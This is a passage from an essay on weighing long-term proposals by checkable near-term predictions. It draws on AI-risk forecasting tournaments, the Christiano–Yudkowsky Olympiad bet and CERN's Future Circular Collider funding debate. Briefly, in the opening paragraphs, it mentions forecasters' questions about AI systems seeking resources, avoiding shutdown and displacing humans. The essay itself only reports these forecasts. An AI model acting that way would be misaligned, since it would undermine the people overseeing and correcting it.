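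An important question can lose its value when it is made checkable. Both groups cared whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. But when the question became whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples, the median participant in each group attached no value to it. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce. If researchers could produce them whether or not AI is dangerous, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

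Another obstacle is that much of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Skeptics put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. For someone who expects the danger after 2100, an uneventful 2030 would provide hardly any evidence about it.

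### How the short-term forecasts have fared

Most of the cruxes don't formally resolve until 2030, but AI has probably already met the one about novel mathematics. The Decoder reported in May 2026, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The skeptics had given such progress a 20% chance by 2030 and the concerned group 10%. Yet by their own forecasts, this result should leave the median skeptic at 0.12% and make the median concerned participant slightly less worried.

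The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored forecasts from its 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants and supplied all the sceptics for the later study. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on mathematics problems.

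This counts against skeptics whose low estimates depended on slow progress. It matters less to those who mainly doubted that AI would want to kill everyone or be able to. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relationship to views on long-term risk. The domain experts in the tournament were not the same people as the concerned group in the later study, so nobody can yet say which side of that study forecasts better.

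### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had tried something similar in 2021, while arguing about how AI would develop. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano expected continuous progress, while Yudkowsky expected a sharp transition around human-level ability. Christiano pressed for predictions that could be checked soon. They found few, partly because Yudkowsky thought the near future too hard to predict with confidence. They settled on the question of whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by the end of 2025.

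Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives final estimates of 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano started lower but raised the estimate after looking at past contests and seeing that an AI might succeed in an easy year. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither model solved the sixth problem, the hardest under Christiano's definition.

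Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2, or one bit of evidence. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favor. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain more credibility than he could lose, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely, so the win is weak support for his larger theory.

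Christiano wrote down in advance how losing the bet should change two forecasts. The chance of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from perhaps 25% to 40%, and the chance of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, in line with the ratio of 2. But Christiano also warned that the bet mostly tested an intuition about theorem proving, a field Christiano had never worked in and one with almost no trend to extrapolate. It was a weak test of whether progress is smooth in areas that attract heavy investment, which was much closer to the real dispute.

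The medal was also partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest usually has two hard problems but had only one that year. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, so the main advance was in reliability. Christiano could fairly conclude that 8% had been too confident, and Yudkowsky could claim one bit. Later results in mathematics are better evidence of rapid progress than the medal, but they don't settle whether AI will change suddenly when it reaches human level either.

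### When a concrete prediction persuades too much

Asking for specific predictions is risky because detail can make a claim more convincing while making it less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe an experiment with professionals at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended, and their average was 0.47%. Two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone, but the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

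Someone defending a proposal, S, could exploit a judge's trust in detail without lying. Suppose S has a 5% chance of succeeding in some way. When the critic asks how, the defender names a technique and its first application, each with a 50% chance of being right if S succeeds. If the two are independent, the detailed story has a 1.25% chance of being right, but a judge may find it more believable than the bare claim that S will succeed.

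The critic can exploit the same detail. If the critic proves that this story is impossible, S still has about a 3.8% chance of succeeding in some other way, which is above the 3.2% it needs to beat N. A judge who identifies S with the story would reject S anyway. MIRI ran a similar risk whenever someone asked which specific failure its theory would prevent.

When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, one concerned participant listed the lack of a concrete story in which everyone dies. Another listed the objection that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability. Both objections are fair, but a more detailed story would answer only the first. The Olympiad forecast avoided this problem because Yudkowsky's credit depended on the result and the two probabilities, not on a story about how an AI would win.

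## Arguing for a collider that may find something unknown

Christiano and Yudkowsky had to wait less than four years to settle their bet. Supporters of a new particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, want governments to pay for results that would start to arrive around 2045. They can promise very precise measurements, but they also hope for discoveries that nobody can describe yet, which are much harder to argue for.

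### What CERN wants to build

The Future Circular Collider (FCC) would be a ring 91 kilometers around, about 200 meters under the French-Swiss border. Its first machine, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles, mainly to study the Higgs boson. Physicists found the Higgs in 2012 with CERN's current machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). That discovery completed the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (Physics Today, 2026) gives the cost as 15.3 billion Swiss francs, about $19 billion. CERN would need several billion francs from outside its budget.

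In May 2026, the CERN Council unanimously named the FCC-ee as its preferred next project in *The 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics*. But the Council called the strategy a scientific vision and not a funding decision. It wants to decide by 2028 whether to build the collider, and construction would start in the early 2030s.

Funding for the collider is uncertain. The Council's president, Costas Fountas, counts €860 million in private pledges and €3 billion in a draft European Union budget in *Regrouping for success* (2026). Germany's research ministry said in 2024 that it couldn't afford its expected share of €4–5 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*. In October 2026, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* still predicted difficult negotiations. Tight budgets evidently threaten existing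 experiments as well as speculative projects. In November, two Nobel laureates joined a protest against Britain's withdrawal of support for an upgrade to LHCb, one of the LHC's experiments, according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal* (2026).

### The case against

Physicists had a much stronger argument for the LHC. Without the Higgs boson, or something else in its role, the Standard Model gave probabilities above 100% for some collisions at energies the LHC could reach. The theory without it had to fail there, so experimenters would find either the Higgs or whatever took its place. With the Higgs included, the theory gives valid probabilities far beyond the energy of any planned machine. It still leaves out dark matter and doesn't explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. But the explanations may lie well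 beyond the FCC's reach, and no theory guarantees that it would find a new particle.

Critics also say the money could do more good elsewhere. In a dossier of objections compiled by the campaign group Noe21, one critic complains that physicists expect tens of billions of dollars for nothing in particular while the world goes to hell. Another objection in the dossier is that the cost estimate is incomplete, partly because the detectors still need pricing. That seems fair, because only one of the six detector designs compared in *Impressions from the FCC Week* (Guimarães da Costa, 2026) has an up-to-date cost estimate, of 333 million francs.

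Rejecting the collider wouldn't automatically free the money for other science. Karl Jakobs, the physicist who served as secretary for the strategy, told Physics Today that many member states are spending more on defense because of the war in Ukraine. A government that saved money on CERN might spend it on defense.

Particle physicists overwhelmingly support the FCC-ee, including the communities in 24 of CERN's 25 member states. This is weak evidence against the critics, because the Council had asked for a plan built around a new collider at CERN. The strategy group compared colliders and didn't have to weigh them against telescopes or vaccines.

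A public debate in France raised the broader question of whether to build the collider, not build it, or do something else. The national commission that ran the debate held an online session on this question, and the transcript, CNDP's *Le projet du Cern* (2026), records 90 participants. *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN* (Terra, 2026) reports that more than 2,400 people had taken part in the whole debate when it ended on October 1. The commission's assessment was due on December 3, and CERN has to respond to it.

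### What supporters can promise

CERN (2026) made both parts of the supporters' case when it announced the strategy. Mark Thomson, its director-general, spoke of "ultra-precise measurements of the Higgs boson", and CERN also claimed "outstanding discovery potential".

The measurements depend largely on counting. Physicists know the energy of an electron–positron collision very precisely. If the collision produces a Higgs boson and a Z boson (a heavy particle that carries the weak nuclear force), they can measure the Z and work out by subtraction what the Higgs carried off. This works even if the Higgs decays into something invisible. The design calls for more than two million Higgs bosons in three years and six trillion Z bosons in four. The random error in a count of N events is about 1/√N of the total, so for two million Higgs bosons it is

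1/√2,000,000 ≈ 0.07%.

The real error would be larger, because detectors miss some events and misidentify others. But a judge can check the reasoning today.

The value of the extra precision is harder to judge. If the results match the Standard Model, a critic can say that $19 billion bought another decimal place, and a supporter can answer that the results ruled out many rival theories. Precise measurements might also reveal something new. By a common rule of thumb, an undiscovered particle shifts the Higgs boson's properties by about 5% divided by the square of the particle's mass in TeV, a unit physicists use for heavy particles. A 5 TeV particle would cause a shift of about 0.2%. The FCC-ee couldn't produce such a particle, because its collisions would reach only 0.365 TeV, but experimenters might just be able to detect the shift.

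Supporters can't say which unknown particle the collider would find, and naming one gives critics a specific claim to dispute. According to ÖAW, the Austrian Academy of Sciences, Thomson hopes to find a whole family of Higgs bosons. Critics can reply that no established theory requires one. Dark matter is a more familiar hope, but the CERN Council itself says that dark matter could show up in different ways and that physicists should search for it with a variety of experiments, including some without accelerators.

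An argument about the Superconducting Super Collider has the same two halves. The US Congress canceled this 83-kilometer ring in Texas in 1993, after construction had begun. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, argues that the collider would probably have found the Higgs boson years before the LHC did, and that it might have revealed things physicists still can't reach. The first claim is easy to defend because physicists now know the Higgs boson's mass, and the collider was designed with ample energy to produce it. Nobody can check the second claim, because the collider was never finished.

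### Twenty routes to a discovery

Suppose a collider could lead to a major discovery by twenty independent routes, each with a 0.3% chance. A critic who dismisses any one route will be right 99.7% of the time. But the chance that all twenty fail is 0.997²⁰, or 94.2%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5.8%. If a discovery is worth 100 units, the routes together have an expected value of 5.8, a little more than that of direction S.

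Such a collider is hard to defend in a debate that narrows to a single claim, because the critic wins whichever route to a discovery the debaters discuss. The proposer also can't list most of the routes. In the 1970s, experimenters at the SPEAR collider in California found the tau, a heavy relative of the electron. Few physicists had expected it, so it was unlikely to appear in a list of reasons to build the machine.

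The critic can fairly reply that anyone can invent unnamed routes for any project. Supporters of a giant telescope could also claim twenty, and the collider's supporters could claim forty, which would raise their total to 11.3%. Supporters therefore have to base these numbers on past discovery rates, such as how often a new collider has led to an important discovery that nobody predicted. The tau counts, but the Higgs boson doesn't, because theorists had predicted it decades earlier.

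The record of comparable colliders is too short to test a claim that the next one has a small chance of finding a surprise. Suppose ten comparable machines had found none. If each had a 30% chance, that would happen only about 3% of the time, so the record would be good evidence against the 30% figure. If each had a 5.8% chance, it would happen 55% of the time. Similarly strong evidence against 5.8% would take about fifty machines without a surprise, and nobody has built that many comparable colliders. Critics can also argue that the past rate of surprises no longer applies, because earlier theories had gaps at energies that the next machine at the time could reach.

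A judge should also ask whether the routes are independent. Suppose all twenty require a new particle within the machine's reach, which has a 1% chance of existing, and each route has a 30% chance of working if it does. Each route still has a 0.3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 1%.

Even if the judge accepts 5.8%, the critic can win by attacking the measurements and the unnamed discoveries separately. Suppose the collider costs 10 units, its measurements are worth 7, and the unnamed discoveries add 5.8. The total is 12.8, so the collider is worth building, although neither part is worth 10 alone. Supporters can also exploit the division by answering doubts about either part by pointing to the other. The judge should make them put a value on each part and add the two.

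### What it is worth to be able to stop

So far we have assumed that the funder must pay for all of a program or none of it. Often it can pay for a small part first and stop if that goes badly. Suppose a different program costs 11 units and has an 8% chance of returning 100. If the funder commits the full amount at the start, the expected net return is 0.08 × 100 − 11 = −3, so it should refuse.

Now suppose the first stage costs 1 and the rest costs 10. The first stage gives a good sign 90% of the time if the program is sound and 10% if it isn't. The funder will pay the remaining 10 only after a good sign.

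1. The chance of a good sign is 0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.10 = 0.164.
2. After a good sign, the chance that the program is sound is 0.072/0.164, or 43.9%. Continuing is then worth 43.9 − 10 = 33.9.
3. After a bad sign, the chance is about 1%. Continuing would lose about 9, so the funder stops.
4. The whole plan is worth −1 + 0.164 × 33.9, or about 4.6.

The staged plan is therefore worth about 7.6 more than committing at once. The funder stops 83.6% of the time and saves 10 each time, or 8.4 on average. But it sometimes stops a sound program, which loses 0.8 on average.

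The staged plan is less likely to succeed than committing at once (7.2% versus 8%), because a sound program sometimes gives a bad sign and is stopped. If two debaters argue about whether the program will succeed, the answer is "probably not" for both plans. The staged plan looks slightly worse, even though it is better, because the chance of success doesn't include the value of being able to stop.

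So the near-term evidence a critic asks for may be valuable, provided the funder can act on it and the first stage is good at producing it. Direction S had only a 10% chance of an early result if sound and a 2% chance if not. With a first stage that weak, the plan in this example would lose about 0.5, and the funder would do better to refuse from the start.

### How far a collider can be staged

This option value shrinks as CERN has to spend more on a collider before learning anything. In the table, the total cost stays at 11 while the first stage gets more expensive.

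| Spent before the first sign | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 3.7 (a third of the cost) | 2.3 |
| 6.5 | about 0 |
| 11 (everything) | −3 |

Digging the tunnel accounts for slightly more than a third of the FCC-ee's cost, according to Jakobs. Neither an empty tunnel nor half a ring provides evidence about new particles. The collider would produce its first collisions only after CERN had spent nearly all the construction money, which puts the physics close to the bottom row.

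The engineering is easier to test in stages. CERN plans a reference design by 2028 and a technical design between 2029 and 2032, before construction starts in 2032 or 2033. It planned to finish 27 test drillings and more than 80 kilometers of seismic surveys by the end of 2026, and it has signed a contract for about 100 more drillings. It has also installed a mock-up of a tunnel section about 30 meters long, and physicists at a Swiss laboratory are testing a way to produce positrons. This work could show that the rock is unsuitable or the budget is too low while stopping would still cost little, but it provides no evidence about whether there is anything new to find.

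The best early evidence about new particles would probably come from the upgraded LHC, which will run from 2030 to 2041 and should collect more than five times as much data as before. The LHC shut down at the end of June 2026 for about four years, and the Council plans to make its decision in the middle of that shutdown, with no new collisions to study. Construction of the FCC-ee would then begin before the upgraded LHC had collected most of its data.

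CERN could wait for those data, but it wants to avoid a long gap between machines, during which it might lose people who know how to build and run them. Canelli says that canceling the Texas collider fractured the long-term vision for American particle physics. Waiting therefore carries a risk for CERN that it didn't for the funder in the worked example, who could wait for a sign and pay only for the first stage.

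Some rival designs are linear colliders, which would be easier to build in stages because they can start short and be extended. One such design, CLIC, would start at 380 GeV. A version reaching 550 GeV would cost about 60% as much as the FCC-ee, and one reaching 1,500 GeV would cost about the same. The CERN Council considers the linear machines weaker overall because they would produce far fewer collisions at low energies. Its preferred fallback is a reduced FCC-ee with two experiments instead of four, less power and no study of the top quark. This would save only about 15%, although CERN could add the missing parts later.

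After the FCC-ee, CERN could also reuse the tunnel and much of the equipment for a proton collider reaching about 100 TeV. If the FCC-ee found a small shift in the Higgs boson's properties, governments would have a better reason to pay for the second machine. That is a real advantage of building in stages, but the first stage costs $19 billion. A judge should also be careful about giving the project much credit for a second machine, since supporters can claim follow-up projects almost as easily as unnamed discoveries.

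An option to stop is valuable only if the funder uses it for the right reasons. Canelli writes that the Texas collider and the LHC faced similar resistance, and that they differed in whether their backers saw the project through, not in the physics. In the worked example, if politicians have a 50% chance of canceling the program even after a good sign, its value falls from 4.6 to 1.8. If they instead always continue after a bad sign because they have already spent so much, its value falls to −3, the same as committing at once.

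It also helps to have an alternative in case the proposal is refused. Fountas says that CERN will compare options on paper for some member states, but that the Council did not support developing alternatives alongside the FCC-ee's reference design. Working on one design saves money and helps keep physicists united, but it will make a refusal in 2028 more damaging for CERN. One possible substitute is a similar collider proposed in China. Yifang Wang, who leads that project, told Physics Today that China's physicists will seek approval for it again if the FCC-ee has not been approved by 2029.
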